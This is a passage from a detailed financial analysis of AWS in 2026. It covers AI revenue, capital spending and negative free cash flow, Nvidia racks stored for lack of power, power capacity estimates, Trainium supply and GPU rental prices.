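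AI's run rate of over $25 billion was about 15% of AWS's total of $169 billion in July, or somewhat more. This share depends on what Amazon counts as AI, which it doesn't define. Jassy says AI customers also use many ordinary processors, for example when agents run software tools, and Amazon may count that as core business. Amazon's chip business also has a run rate of over $25 billion, but it overlaps with both AI and core services, so adding it to the AI figure would count some sales twice.

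Core services have also contributed a lot of the growth. AWS's run rate rose by $46 billion between mid-2025 and mid-2026. AI revenue at least doubled over that year, so it contributed at least $12.5 billion of the increase, but no more than its whole run rate. If that run rate was close to $25 billion, core services contributed at least $21 billion. Companies are still moving their ordinary computing to the cloud, and some of AWS's growth would have happened without any shortage of AI chips.

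The labs account for 41% of the backlog while AI accounts for 15% of revenue, so the labs' biggest bills must still be to come. OpenAI's Trainium capacity, for instance, doesn't start until 2027. The 2026 revenue figures are therefore good evidence that AWS can sell its current capacity, but much weaker evidence that the labs will be able to pay for what they have reserved.

### The forecast for 2027 and 2028

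Jassy forecast growth of more than 40%. At 40% a year, AWS's run rate would rise from $184 billion to about $361 billion by the third quarter of 2028. AWS would have to grow almost 9% per quarter for two years, matching the pace of its latest quarter.

This calculation assumes smooth growth and ignores the word "more". It also starts from a single quarter, while Jassy's forecast is for calendar years. If AWS grows by another 9% in the fourth quarter, its 2026 revenue will be about $176 billion. At 40% annual growth, revenue would then be $246 billion in 2027 and $345 billion in 2028.

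Those two years add up to about $590 billion, slightly more than the entire September backlog, which customers will use up over a much longer period. If the contracts had an average of 5.5 years left and customers used them at an even pace, they would bring in about $105 billion in 2027, or 43% of the forecast. AWS would need to earn the rest from pay-as-you-go customers, short contracts, renewals and deals it hasn't signed yet. The contracted share could well be higher, because some contracts will end much sooner than the average and AWS will deliver them faster. But "largely sold out" probably doesn't mean that customers have already committed to most of AWS's 2027 revenue. The phrase fits the large blocks of AI capacity much better than the business as a whole.

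Bedrock is the best sign of demand from customers other than the labs. Its customers spent more in the second quarter of 2026 than in all previous quarters combined. In the third quarter, Fortune 500 companies spent nearly seven times as much on it as a year earlier, and the number of tokens it processed grew nearly seventeenfold, according to Amazon. Jassy predicted that Bedrock could become as large as EC2 (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). However, Amazon hasn't published Bedrock's revenue, and even after a nearly sevenfold increase, the Fortune 500's spending could be small compared with a $100 billion contract.

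Jassy said in July that he expected the middle of his barbell to become the largest source of AI demand eventually, but that he didn't know whether it would follow the "wildly steep trajectory" of the labs. If it grows more slowly, AWS will depend on the labs for longer, and through 2028 that means depending on two companies whose purchases Amazon is helping to finance.

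## Spending and cash flow: what adding capacity costs Amazon

Amazon has to pay for most of the capacity it has sold long before customers pay to use it. Its capital expenditure was about $128 billion in 2025. In February, Amazon (2026) reported its annual results and planned to spend about $200 billion in 2026. Jassy raised that to $220 billion in July. In October, Amazon kept that plan and said it would spend significantly more in 2027, 鲍 reported.

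Spending will therefore rise by about 72% in 2026, but the capacity Amazon gets for it will rise by less. Jassy attributed the last $20 billion to the price of memory, so it adds no capacity beyond what the original $200 billion was meant to buy.

### What the totals include

The $220 billion is for the whole company, including warehouses and the robots and satellites that D'Innocenzio mentions. Amazon doesn't publish a plan for AWS alone, but Gerut (2026), in *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*, gives some idea of AWS's share. AWS's property and equipment grew from $190 billion to $223 billion in the first three months of 2026, while Amazon as a whole spent $43 billion. The two measures don't match exactly, because the AWS figures deduct wear on older equipment and include purchases that Amazon hadn't yet paid for. Still, most of the spending probably went to AWS.

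Press reports give two figures for Amazon's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026, $75.9 billion and $77.3 billion. The larger figure is almost certainly the amount before subtracting incentives and proceeds from selling assets. Amazon's tables for the second quarter show a similar gap. It bought $54.2 billion of property and equipment and got back $1.1 billion from incentives and asset sales. Its executives quote the net figure, $53.1 billion, as "cash CapEx".

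Amazon's twelve-month totals confirm that $75.9 billion is the net figure for the third quarter of 2026. Net purchases rose from $169.0 billion in the year to June to $210.7 billion in the year to September, an increase of $41.7 billion. The later total replaces the third quarter of 2025, when Amazon spent $34.2 billion according to CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results* (2025), with the third quarter of 2026. Adding the increase to that $34.2 billion gives $75.9 billion.

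That is 43% more than in the second quarter. It brings spending for the first nine months of 2026 to about $172 billion and leaves $48 billion of the annual plan for the fourth quarter, so Amazon will either spend much less in that quarter or exceed the plan. Some of the third quarter's spending may have paid for earlier deliveries, since Amazon's unpaid bills for property and equipment grew by $20.6 billion in the first half of the year. A single quarter's spending is therefore a poor measure of the capacity Amazon added in that quarter.

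### When the money goes out and when it comes back

Amazon starts paying for a building about two years before it can bill customers for the capacity, and buys the servers only a few months before. In his 2026 letter, Jassy put that gap at 6 to 24 months, depending on the component.

The building lasts 30 years or more and the servers last five to six, so one building can house five or six generations of servers. The first generation uses the most cash because Amazon also has to pay for the building, while later generations need only new servers.

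On the July call, Jassy said servers and network equipment take "a little less than three years" on average to break even, according to Statementdog's transcript. That estimate doesn't include the cost of the building. At that rate, $100 of servers returns about $33 a year, or $165 over the usual five-year contract. If the customer stops paying after two years and nobody else wants the servers, Amazon recovers only $66.

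A 33% return on servers is believable for AWS as a whole, based on a rough check against its accounts. AWS's operating profit in the first quarter of 2026, multiplied by four, was about $57 billion, or 27% of the average value of its property and equipment over that quarter. The cash return must be higher, because operating profit is calculated after subtracting depreciation, the yearly charge for equipment wearing out. A 33% return is less certain for AI, because AWS's figures include older services whose equipment Amazon has already partly written off, which makes the return look higher.

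### A worked example

Suppose a cloud company has bought $100 of servers every year for many years, and customers rent all of them. Starting the year after purchase, each server earns a third of its price annually after running costs (rounded to $33 per $100). The company retires each server after five years. It then increases its purchases by 72% a year for two years and keeps them flat after that. The figures are invented except the 72%, which matches Amazon's planned increase in 2026.

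| Year | Spent on new servers | Original cost of servers running | Cash from customers | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $500 | $165 | +$65 |
| 1 | $172 | $500 | $165 | −$7 |
| 2 | $296 | $572 | $189 | −$107 |
| 3 | $296 | $768 | $253 | −$43 |
| 4 | $296 | $964 | $318 | +$22 |
| 5 | $296 | $1,160 | $383 | +$87 |
| 6 | $296 | $1,356 | $447 | +$151 |
| 7 | $296 | $1,480 | $488 | +$192 |

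In year 2, the company is $107 short even though every server is in use and will earn a profit. It pays the full price of this year's larger batch but collects only a third of what it paid for last year's smaller one. The shortfall shrinks in year 3 because purchases stop growing while income from the earlier batches keeps rising. By year 4, the company has a surplus again.

A third year of 72% growth would raise purchases to $509 and the year 3 shortfall to $256, and the company wouldn't have a surplus until year 5. Amazon plans a third year of growth but hasn't given a rate. In July Jassy said free cash flow would recover once revenue grows faster than capital expenditure, "which will happen at some point".

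The example also leaves out buildings. With a two-year lead time, the company would have to start paying in year 0 for space for the servers it would buy in year 2, so its cash flow would start to fall earlier and fall further. Interest on borrowed money and any delay between buying a server and switching it on would add to the shortfall.

Even in this favorable case, the company needs six years to make up its accumulated shortfall, and nine to collect more in total than if it had kept buying $100 of servers a year. By then the five-year contracts on the servers from years 1 and 2 have ended, so the investment pays off fully only if customers sign new contracts for later generations of servers.

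### Amazon's free cash flow since 2025

Amazon's figures have followed the first years of this pattern. The table shows totals for the twelve months up to each date, which smooth out the effect of the holiday season.

| Twelve months to | Cash from operations | Net purchases of property and equipment | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $130.7 billion | $115.9 billion | +$14.8 billion |
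| December 2025 | $139.5 billion | $128.3 billion | +$11.2 billion |
| March 2026 | $148.5 billion | $147.3 billion | +$1.2 billion |
| June 2026 | $161.4 billion | $169.0 billion | −$7.6 billion |
| September 2026 | $168.3 billion | $210.7 billion | −$42.4 billion |

Amazon's businesses brought in more cash than ever in the latest twelve months, 29% more than in the twelve before, but purchases grew by 82%. The twelve-month total of cash left after purchases fell between June and September because a quarter with $75.9 billion of purchases replaced one with $34.2 billion.

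Amazon's profits look much stronger than its cash flow. In the third quarter, Amazon reported an operating margin of 13.9%, its highest ever. Amazon subtracts a server's full price from free cash flow as soon as it pays, but subtracts only a small part from profit in the first months, as depreciation. If the servers last four years instead of five or six, or customers leave early, the cost will reduce profits later.

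Free cash flow will probably stay negative in 2027. If cash from operations grew by another 29%, it would reach about $217 billion in the year to September 2027. That is slightly less than Amazon plans to spend in 2026, and Amazon expects to spend significantly more in 2027. 华尔街见闻 describes a recording, obtained by Business Insider, of a September staff meeting where John Felton, AWS's finance chief, jokingly congratulated Prasad Kalyanaraman, who oversees building AI infrastructure, on turning the company's free cash flow negative. Kalyanaraman said he expected it to stay negative for the next few years or so.

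### Borrowing to fill the gap

So far Amazon has filled the gap mainly with debt. In the first half of 2026, it spent $24.9 billion more on property and equipment than its operations brought in. It spent another $39.8 billion on acquisitions and private investments, a category that includes its OpenAI stock. Free cash flow excludes this second amount. The two amounts total about $65 billion. Amazon raised $67 billion of new long-term debt in those six months, and its cash and marketable securities were $123 billion at both the start and the end.

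Amazon's acquisitions and investments used more cash than the shortfall on property and equipment did, so free cash flow alone leaves out the larger part of the strain on the company.

Long-term debt almost doubled in those six months, from $65.6 billion to $128.9 billion. Amazon can afford this, because its operating profit in the second quarter was $27.5 billion and its interest expense was $1.3 billion, up from $0.5 billion a year earlier. Jassy told investors in October that Amazon could fund the plan, and nothing in the accounts suggests otherwise for 2026 or 2027. The debt does make a mistake more expensive, because Amazon has to repay it even if the labs don't pay their bills.

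Suppliers provide some short-term credit as well. Amazon takes delivery of a lot of equipment before it pays, which is why its unpaid bills grew so much. It can't postpone those payments for long, and it has begun to pay for some racks before they reach the data center.

### The plan to sell chips and rent them back

Amazon is also trying to own less of the equipment by selling about $8 billion of advanced Nvidia chips to investors, according to KSL's *Amazon seeks to offload $8 billion of Nvidia chips to investors*, a summary of a Financial Times story from early October. The News International's *Amazon seeks to offload billions of Nvidia chips to investors* (2026) adds that Amazon had held talks in the preceding weeks to gauge investors' interest. Neither report mentions an agreement to the deal.

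The buyer would be a new company created for the deal. It would raise at most 10% of the money from shareholders and borrow the rest, according to RYT9 (2026), a Thai news site that summarized the same story. At a price of $8 billion, that is at least $7.2 billion of debt and at most $0.8 billion of equity. Outside investors would hold all the shares so that Amazon could take the chips off its balance sheet. Amazon would receive the $8 billion upfront and lease the chips back for use in its data centers, paying rent over the following years.

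Customers would not notice the sale, because AWS would have as much capacity as before. The $8 billion is also a small sum for Amazon, which spends that much in about 13 days at its rate of $220 billion a year. The sale matters mostly because, if investors like this deal, Amazon can repeat it with newer chips and keep building without showing as much debt.

The deal could also make free cash flow harder to interpret. Amazon subtracts sale proceeds from its purchases, so if accountants treat the deal as a true sale, free cash flow could rise by up to $8 billion that quarter even though the business hasn't changed. The rent would reduce free cash flow later. Subtracting the proceeds from free cash flow would make the periods before and after the sale easier to compare.

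The amount of risk Amazon would shed depends on the length of the lease. With a short lease, investors would bear the loss if the chips became worth less than expected. If Amazon promised to rent the chips for most of their working lives, it would keep most of that risk, and the deal would be much like a loan secured on the chips. It isn't clear from the published terms how much of the risk Amazon would keep.

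华尔街见闻 suggests a link between the $8 billion deal and the Nvidia racks, also worth $8 billion, that Amazon expected to receive in August and September. But it also cites the Financial Times' sources, who say the chips in the deal are already installed in more than ten data centers in five states. The matching totals could easily be a coincidence, since Amazon's negative free cash flow is reason enough for it to want the money.

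### Whether Amazon could stop

Jassy's promise not to buy servers if demand disappears deserves to be taken seriously. In the worked example, if the company stopped buying servers in year 3, it would have a surplus of $253 instead of a shortfall of $43, as long as customers kept paying for the machines already running. A steelmaker with a half-built mill can't improve its cash flow nearly as fast.

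The argument depends mostly on that condition, though. By the end of year 2, the company in the example has spent $468 on its larger batches of servers and recovered only $57. If the customers who had ordered those servers went bankrupt then, canceling the next order would not recover the rest. The company would have to find new customers, perhaps at a much lower price, since a slump that bankrupted an AI lab would probably leave other clouds with spare chips too.

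Spending on buildings is harder to stop, because Amazon would already have paid for much of the space due to open in the next two years. It could leave a finished hall empty and fill it later. A delay of a year or two isn't ruinous over a 30-year life, but Amazon would earn nothing on the money it had spent on the hall in the meantime.

Amazon's sales contracts also limit its freedom to stop adding capacity. It has already sold most of its large blocks for 2027, so it must provide the servers for those customers even if new orders dry up or memory becomes too expensive. In July executives said that new long-term contracts would take higher component costs into account, but it's unclear from the transcript who pays when costs rise under older contracts. The freedom Jassy describes therefore applies mostly to 2028 and later, and to capacity that AWS hasn't sold yet.

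### Spending as evidence of demand

Amazon's spending is better evidence of demand than anything Jassy said on the podcast, because it costs Amazon money. If Amazon privately doubted its orders, it would be foolish to turn positive free cash flow into a $42 billion outflow and nearly double its long-term debt. Spending on servers is stronger evidence than spending on buildings. Amazon buys servers only months before use, so most of them should be for customers it has already found, whereas its spending on buildings reflects a forecast about 2028.

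Besides confidence in demand, Amazon may have a competitive reason to build. In his letter, Jassy wrote that Amazon was "investing to be the meaningful leader" and would not be conservative about it. A company that fears losing the biggest market in its history to Microsoft or Google might deliberately build ahead of its orders, thinking that too little capacity would cost it more than too much. Outsiders would find this hard to distinguish from building for customers who have already signed. The customer commitments Jassy cited in the same letter help only roughly, since he gave no percentage.

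Amazon's confidence doesn't guarantee that its customers will be able to pay. At Jassy's rate of return, servers that AWS switches on at the end of 2026 won't earn back their cost until late 2029. Those it switches on at the end of 2027, a year whose capacity he called largely sold out, won't do so until late 2030. The labs have to keep paying until then for Amazon to break even on the machines.

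## Internal documents and power data: Nvidia chips delivered before they can be switched on

In October 2026, shortly before the podcast came out, Business Insider reported that Amazon was keeping new Nvidia AI servers in warehouses because some of its data centers didn't have enough electricity to run them. Its reporters had seen internal emails from August, obtained the recording of the September staff meeting and talked to people who knew about the matter. Amazon was receiving billions of dollars' worth of chips it couldn't yet use, which is awkward for a company that says it has almost no computing capacity left to sell.

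### Early Rack Receipt

The servers are Nvidia's GB300 racks. Each holds 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, according to Dell, which builds them. Sunil (2026) reports in *Amazon’s $5 billion Nvidia AI servers sit idle in warehouses* that AWS expected to receive about $5 billion worth at US facilities in August, and that one email contained a projection of another $3 billion worth each month "for the foreseeable future". These are forecasts, and Amazon hasn't published what arrived.

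AWS planned to take the racks under a new process called Early Rack Receipt, which makes Amazon the owner of a finished rack before it reaches the data center. 华尔街见闻 reported that Amazon used to pay only after installing the equipment, so suppliers had to finance it until then. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) puts the old handover slightly earlier, when the finished rack arrived at the data center. Either way, the new process shifts much of the cost of building delays from suppliers to Amazon.

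Amazon accepted this because the racks are scarce and might go to another buyer if it didn't take them early, according to *Amazon lagert Nvidia-Racks zwischen, was bremst die Rechenzentren?* (SecurityDog, 2026), a German summary of the story.

That can make sense even if some racks sit idle for a while. Jassy says servers break even in a little less than three years, so $3 billion of them return about $83 million a month once they are running. If a batch that size spends a month in a warehouse, that money comes in a month late. If Amazon lost the batch to a rival and had to wait six months for another, it would put off about $500 million. But the racks lose value while they wait, because Nvidia is about to replace this generation with Vera Rubin.

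The larger figure for August may be a one-time effect of the new process. In the month a company moves the handover earlier, it takes over the usual month's deliveries plus everything already in transit. If this explains the extra $2 billion, which is two-thirds of a normal month's deliveries, Amazon moved the handover about 20 days earlier. But Nvidia may instead have shipped more racks in August.

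Early Rack Receipt also slightly weakens Jassy's assurance that Amazon can stop buying servers if demand disappears. Kalyanaraman, who oversees AWS's AI infrastructure, has a rule that Amazon does better the later it spends its capital. Amazon is now breaking that rule for about $36 billion of racks a year, or 16% of its planned spending for 2026. It therefore has less time to change its mind about those racks, though probably only weeks less.

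Warehoused racks also don't affect AWS's profit margin, which is otherwise a useful sign of whether its machines are busy. 华尔街见闻 points out that companies mostly book such racks as construction in progress and don't depreciate them until they enter service. AWS could therefore keep thousands of racks in warehouses and still report a margin of 39%.

### What Amazon disputes

The emails are better evidence of the deliveries than of what was delaying installation. Sunil cites people familiar with the matter as saying that some sites had room for more racks but too little power to turn them on, while 华尔街见闻 attributes the same statement to the internal documents. According to one email, an AWS team had no "clear forecasted path" for installing the racks it was about to receive. A lack of power could explain that, but so could late cooling equipment or a schedule that nobody had shared with the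 team. Analysts at the research firm Bernstein said that power permits, cooling, electrical equipment, construction and hardware all move at their own pace, so they rarely come together at the right time.

An Amazon spokesperson called storing finished racks "best business practice". The company says it regularly keeps hardware near a site until power is ready, and denies lacking a workable overall plan for installing the racks. That denial is compatible with the email, since the company could have a schedule that one team doesn't know about.

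Amazon's answer confirms the main point, that finished racks wait for electricity. Storing equipment near a site may be routine, but owning it at that stage is new. The disagreement is over how many racks are waiting and whether the wait is longer than Amazon planned.

### The September staff meeting

In September, Kalyanaraman told staff he had promised Jassy in 2023 that AWS would be out of its capacity shortage by 2027. He now expects demand to exceed capacity in 2027 as well.

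Kalyanaraman's remarks are better evidence for Jassy's claim than Jassy's own repetitions of it. Kalyanaraman runs the construction program, and he was admitting to colleagues, not investors, that he would miss a target. But he isn't independent, because he works for Jassy, and surging demand is a more flattering explanation for a shortage than slow building. The missed target also shows how badly Amazon can misjudge its own supply and demand four years ahead. Jassy's "good chunk" of 2028 is also a share of a forecast, though one that looks less far ahead.

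Some of the delay comes from a lack of workers, which spending more on chips doesn't fix. West Texas has so few plumbers and electricians that Amazon is paying to build housing for construction crews, who will live there for the two or three years it takes to finish the project.

AWS also has an internal dashboard called "Secured Power at Risk", which tracks electricity that Amazon has arranged but might not get. It covers bottlenecks in transmission lines, requests to cut consumption, and "use it or lose it" clauses, under which Amazon can forfeit its share of the grid's power if a project misses a milestone. Such a clause can turn a short delay, such as one caused by a shortage of electricians, into a long one, because Amazon may have to find power for the site again.

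Local opposition is another obstacle. Uko (2026), in *Amazon warns $68 billion in blocked data centers threatens US AI lead*, reported that AWS chief Matt Garman complained about 100 proposed bans and pledged a $1 billion fund for communities. The $68 billion in blocked data centers probably covers the whole industry, because Amazon used the figure to argue about the US lead in AI. Garman also said foreign countries were spreading misinformation about data centers to slow the US down.

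Jassy made a similar complaint on the podcast, saying that politicians and opportunists like to have an easy villain. According to 华尔街见闻, he said that golf courses use 200 times as much water as Amazon's data centers, and that Amazon runs its backup generators only about ten hours a year, for maintenance. Even if both claims are true, neither addresses how much a data center draws from the local grid, and AWS is short of electricity.

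### How much power AWS has

AWS added 3.9 gigawatts of power in 2025, or about 325 megawatts a month, according to TechRadar's *'AI is a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity'* (2026), which reports on Jassy's shareholder letter. Amazon doesn't say how much power it had in total, so its promise to double that total by the end of 2027 is hard to convert into gigawatts.

The research firm Cleanview, cited by 华尔街见闻, estimates that Amazon's operating data centers have a capacity of 13.9 gigawatts, 69% more than Microsoft's and about twice as much as Google's or Meta's. Amazon is developing another 44 gigawatts in 16 US states.

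If AWS had 13.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, it would have to add about 580 megawatts a month to double its power in two years, almost 80% faster than in 2025. The true figure could be quite different, because Cleanview made its estimate later and may count power in another way, and AWS also has data centers abroad. But at the 2025 pace, AWS would add only 7.8 gigawatts in two years, which would double its power only if it had started with 7.8 gigawatts or less. The target therefore almost certainly requires AWS to build faster than it did in 2025.

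The 44 gigawatts in development would take more than six years to build, even at the faster pace. But a project in development may still lack a permit, a grid connection or a building. 华尔街见闻 reports that by April 2026, about half of the US data centers due to start up that year faced delay or cancellation. Only about 5 of the 16 gigawatts that companies had planned were under construction. These figures cover the whole industry, and Amazon may be doing better than average, but they are a reason not to assume that all 44 gigawatts will be built.

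### How much power the racks need

A rough estimate of the number of Nvidia racks helps in judging whether they are too much for AWS's power supply as a whole. ServeTheHome, a site that reviews server hardware, uses a price of about $3.7 million for a rack of the previous model, the GB200, and expects the GB300 to cost somewhat more because it has bigger accelerators and more liquid cooling. At $4 million per rack, $3 billion buys 750 racks with 54,000 GPUs.

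If each GPU draws two kilowatts, as assumed in the earlier estimates, a rack draws 144 kilowatts and a month's delivery draws 108 megawatts. The table compares these deliveries with the power AWS adds and with Jassy's statement that Amazon installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds.

| | AI chips per month | Power |
|---|---|---|
| GB300 racks expected in August ($5 billion) | 90,000 | 180 MW |
| GB300 racks expected in each later month ($3 billion) | 54,000 | 108 MW |
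| All AI chips, at one every 14 seconds | 188,000 | 375 MW |
| Power AWS added per month in 2025 | | 325 MW |
| Power AWS would have to add per month to double 13.9 GW in two years | | 580 MW |

A normal month's racks would take up a third of the power AWS added per month in 2025, and less than a fifth of what it would add per month at the faster pace. The price per rack hardly changes this, since the racks would need 117 megawatts at $3.7 million each and 86 megawatts at $5 million. Even if each rack needed 50% more power than assumed, a month's racks would take up only half of the 2025 monthly additions.

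But the Nvidia racks share the new power with everything else AWS installs. At two kilowatts per chip, the AI chips alone would need more than the 2025 additions. If the chips other than the GB300s, many of them Trainium, need only one kilowatt each, the AI chips' total falls to about 240 megawatts, before counting ordinary servers. AWS seems to have enough new power for the chips it is installing, but little to spare unless it is already building much faster than in 2025.

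The margin could stay thin in 2027. AWS plans to add 2 million Nvidia GPUs in 2027 and 2028, after an earlier commitment to more than a million, according to TechRadar's *AWS is preparing to unleash 2 million more Nvidia GPUs*. *Morgan Stanley Trims Amazon's 2027 Trainium3 Forecast to 2 Million Chips* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the bank expects a supply of 2 million Trainium3 chips in 2027. If half of the Nvidia GPUs arrive that year, AWS will have about 3 million new accelerators to power. They would need 4 to 6 gigawatts, depending on whether a Trainium chip takes one kilowatt or two. AWS could power them if it is on course to double its power capacity, but not if it only repeats its 2025 additions.

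### Total power, or power in the right place

On these numbers, AWS had enough electricity in total to power all of its GB300 racks, but for several reasons it can't send racks wherever it has power.

Cooling is one reason Nvidia chips can be delivered before they can be switched on. The cloud company Lambda installed its first GB300 racks in "high-density liquid-cooled datacenters", according to its *Gigawatt-Scale AI Factories*. Amazon can't use an older, air-cooled hall for these racks until it refits the hall, even if there is spare electricity.

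Density also explains how a site can have plenty of floor space but too little power. Suppose Amazon designed a hall for 1,000 racks that draw 15 kilowatts each. Its 15 megawatts would power only 104 GB300 racks at 144 kilowatts each. Nearly 900 positions would stay empty unless Amazon got a bigger grid connection. These numbers are invented, but any hall has the same problem when new racks draw far more power than the ones it was built for.

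If AWS has a contract to provide OpenAI or Anthropic with a certain amount of Trainium capacity at a site, it also can't fill that site with Nvidia racks just because they arrived first. And a site may get no new power for months and then a few hundred megawatts at once, while the racks arrive every week.

The racks therefore seem to have ended up in warehouses mainly because power wasn't available at the right place and time. But a shortage of spare power overall makes such delays matter more. If AWS had plenty across its sites, it could usually put the racks in another suitable hall when one site's connection was late. Because it has little, each delay leaves racks in storage.

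### How many racks are waiting

The value of the racks in storage depends on how fast they arrive and how long they stay. At $3 billion of deliveries a month, Amazon would have about $1.4 billion of racks in warehouses at any time if the typical wait were two weeks, and $9 billion if it were three months. Amazon hasn't disclosed how long the wait is, so the monthly deliveries are of little use for estimating the number of idle chips.

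Amazon could have had up to $11 billion worth of racks in storage at the end of October, if they arrived as the emails projected and it had installed none of them. That is 2,750 racks with 198,000 GPUs, about as many AI chips as AWS installs in a month. They would need roughly 400 megawatts, or 3% of the power that Cleanview attributes to Amazon. The estimate assumes that Amazon had no older racks in storage and that the new process covers all its GB300 purchases.

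The real number is probably much lower. Morgan Stanley estimates Trainium3 supply at 1.7 million chips in 2026, or about 142,000 a month. Adding the 54,000 Nvidia GPUs gives 196,000 AI chips a month, close to the 188,000 that Amazon installs at Jassy's rate. These figures are too rough to subtract, and AWS buys other chips too, but they are not evidence that Amazon receives tens of thousands more GPUs every month than it has room for.

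The headlines about billions of dollars of idle chips can therefore be accurate even if those chips are a small part of AWS. Storing chips for a few weeks would be normal for a company that buys scarce equipment early. But if many racks were waiting for six months, Amazon would have a serious planning failure, with about $18 billion tied up while its free cash flow is negative.

### Idle chips in a sold-out cloud

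AWS can't rent out a rack that has no power, so it can have every powered machine under contract and still own thousands that it can't switch on. The stored racks therefore don't necessarily indicate weak demand, though some commentators read them that way. Amazon may already have sold some of these racks to customers but be unable to deliver them yet.

Amazon's behavior also fits strong demand better than weak demand. A company with too few customers would want its servers delivered late, with suppliers bearing the cost of waiting, as Amazon used to do. Paying early makes sense only if Amazon expects to fill the racks soon after they get power. The emails show that Amazon was willing to spend money on that expectation, though it could be wrong, and fear of losing chips to a rival can lead a company to buy too many.

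Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described a similar situation in November 2025. He said his biggest problem was power, not a surplus of computing, and that Microsoft might have chips in inventory that it couldn't plug in.

Jassy attributed the sold-out capacity to demand for AI, but the documents show that late power also contributed. AWS would have had more capacity to sell in 2026 if its sites had been ready for the racks. The amount depends on how long the racks waited, which is unknown. The upper limit is 400 megawatts, which would have been useful to one large customer but is far less than the gigawatts that the AI labs have ordered.

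The delays that left these racks without power could also recur in 2027. The capacity AWS describes as largely sold out for that year depends on power it hasn't connected yet, so more late connections would make computing scarcer even if demand didn't increase.

### Selling Trainium to customers with their own power

Amazon's plan to sell Trainium outside AWS from late 2027 would put the chips in buildings that use none of AWS's power. Jassy described these sales as a multibillion-dollar business, according to TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026).

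Bloomberg reported on November 29 that Amazon had begun testing Trainium in data centers that AWS didn't build. Voltgrid News' *Amazon Reportedly Tests Trainium Outside AWS, Sales From Late 2027* (2026), which relies on a summary by the research firm TrendForce, adds that Amazon is checking whether the chips work with other companies' network equipment. Amazon plans to sell complete systems, so buyers would have to provide the building, electricity and cooling. It has confirmed only the sales date and hasn't named a buyer or a price.

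The chips may be the harder part. Peter DeSantis, who heads Amazon's chipmaking, has said it is difficult to get enough supply for the next Trainium. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of Amazon's AI chips with its 3-nanometer process, and Nvidia, Apple, AMD and Google all want the same production lines. In December, Morgan Stanley cut its forecast for Trainium3 in 2027 from 2.38 million chips to 2 million. Faisal says the bank blamed TSMC's limited capacity and shortages of components and data center infrastructure, and that Trainium4 is also behind schedule. A long delay would affect the customers who have reserved it for 2028.

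TechSpot's headline about the warehoused racks, "chips are easy to buy, power is not", fairly describes some Nvidia racks in August, but not Trainium. AWS can face different shortages at the same time, and one may ease another. The 380,000 chips that Morgan Stanley removed from its forecast would have needed 380 to 760 megawatts. AWS could use that power for Nvidia racks if it is at sites that can cool them.

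If Trainium stays scarce, every chip that Amazon sells to an outside buyer is one that AWS can't rent out. Amazon may still want to sell them to gain new customers. Voltgrid News reports that most of the Trainium chips at AWS serve Bedrock and a handful of large customers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, and both labs are developing their own chips. Anthropic has also arranged at least $286 billion of capacity based on Google's chips. Amazon is offering discounts and incentives to attract other customers and has gained Pinterest, Uber and Nasdaq. Discounts are odd for a product that Jassy calls nearly fully subscribed, but they make sense if Amazon wants to depend less on Anthropic and OpenAI, which could place their next orders elsewhere.

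If Amazon ships large numbers of Trainium systems to other companies' buildings at the end of 2027 while its own cloud customers are still waiting, AWS is probably short of power by then rather than chips. A small first batch would be consistent with either shortage.

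## Rental prices for AI chips

Most of the evidence about AWS's capacity comes from Amazon, but other companies' rental prices for AI chips are public. A cloud provider earns nothing from idle chips while they lose value, so it has a strong reason to cut its price until someone rents them. If chips with the electricity to run them were plentiful, rental prices would fall across the market.

Rents for older chips would fall first. A new chip does more calculations per watt and per dollar, so a customer who can easily get new ones will rent an old one only at a steep discount. In a real glut, an old chip's rent could drop to little more than the cost of its electricity. The Nvidia racks stored in warehouses for lack of power don't hold rents down.

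### The B200 index

Silicon Data's rental price index for the B200, a chip from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, was at a low of $4.29 per GPU-hour in January 2026. It reached a record $6.11 in March and stood at $6.01 in mid-October, 华尔街见闻 reported. The mid-October price, a week before Jassy's statement, was 40% higher than at its January low.

Silicon Data condenses tens of thousands of data points into an hourly rate for each type of chip, according to *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, a reference guide. The $6.01 version excludes the largest clouds, such as AWS, Microsoft and Google, and mainly covers neoclouds, which are smaller companies such as CoreWeave and Lambda that specialize in renting out AI chips. AWS's prices therefore don't count toward the index, but customers that AWS turns away can still affect it by looking for chips elsewhere.

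The omission also lowers the figure. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* listed a reserved B200 at $12.36 an hour in August, about twice the index.

The research firm SemiAnalysis does include the largest clouds in its index of GPU rental prices. Its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes a weighted average of prices from clouds, marketplaces and resellers, combined with surveys of contract prices. SemiAnalysis designed the index not to jump when the mix of sellers changes. A plain average would rise if an expensive cloud were added, even if no seller had changed its prices.

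Rents fall when supply arrives. In October 2025, Techzine's *GPU prices are sky-high, but poised to collapse* reported a forecast by Cast AI that prices would drop sharply within a few quarters. The forecast looked right for a few weeks. By November, so much new supply had reached the market that a B200 cost only $0.28 an hour more than the older H200, according to the investor Tunguz. The gap later widened to $1.80, and B200 rents rose by 114% in six weeks on an index from the data company Ornn. Silicon Data's index rose by only 42% between its January low and its March record, so it is much more certain that rents rose than by how much.

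### Older chips

Renting an H100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022, cost $2.74 an hour in mid-October on an index of neocloud transactions. The median advertised price that week was $3.53 across 36 listings, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The two samples differ, but a 29% gap is a good reason not to treat advertised prices as what customers pay.

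According to the Silicon Data guide, rents for the older H100 rose by 10% between December 2025 and January 2026, then barely moved in March, while rents for the newer B200 jumped by 24%. The spring shortage was therefore mostly a shortage of the newest chips.

Rich Privorotsky, a trader at Goldman Sachs, wrote on October 16 that the B200, H200, H100 and even the old A100 still earned good rents, although in theory they should lose value quickly. AWS's August prices for a reserved A100, a chip from 2020, were $1.48 to $2.21 an hour. If an A100 uses a kilowatt, including cooling, and electricity costs ten cents per kilowatt-hour, its power costs ten cents an hour. With rents so much higher than the cost of power, the market is far from a glut.

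*Why Blackwell Didn't Ease the H100 Market*, a post on a lender's blog, says smaller companies had to keep using H100s because the largest clouds had already claimed Nvidia's Blackwell production through mid-2026.

### AWS's own price changes

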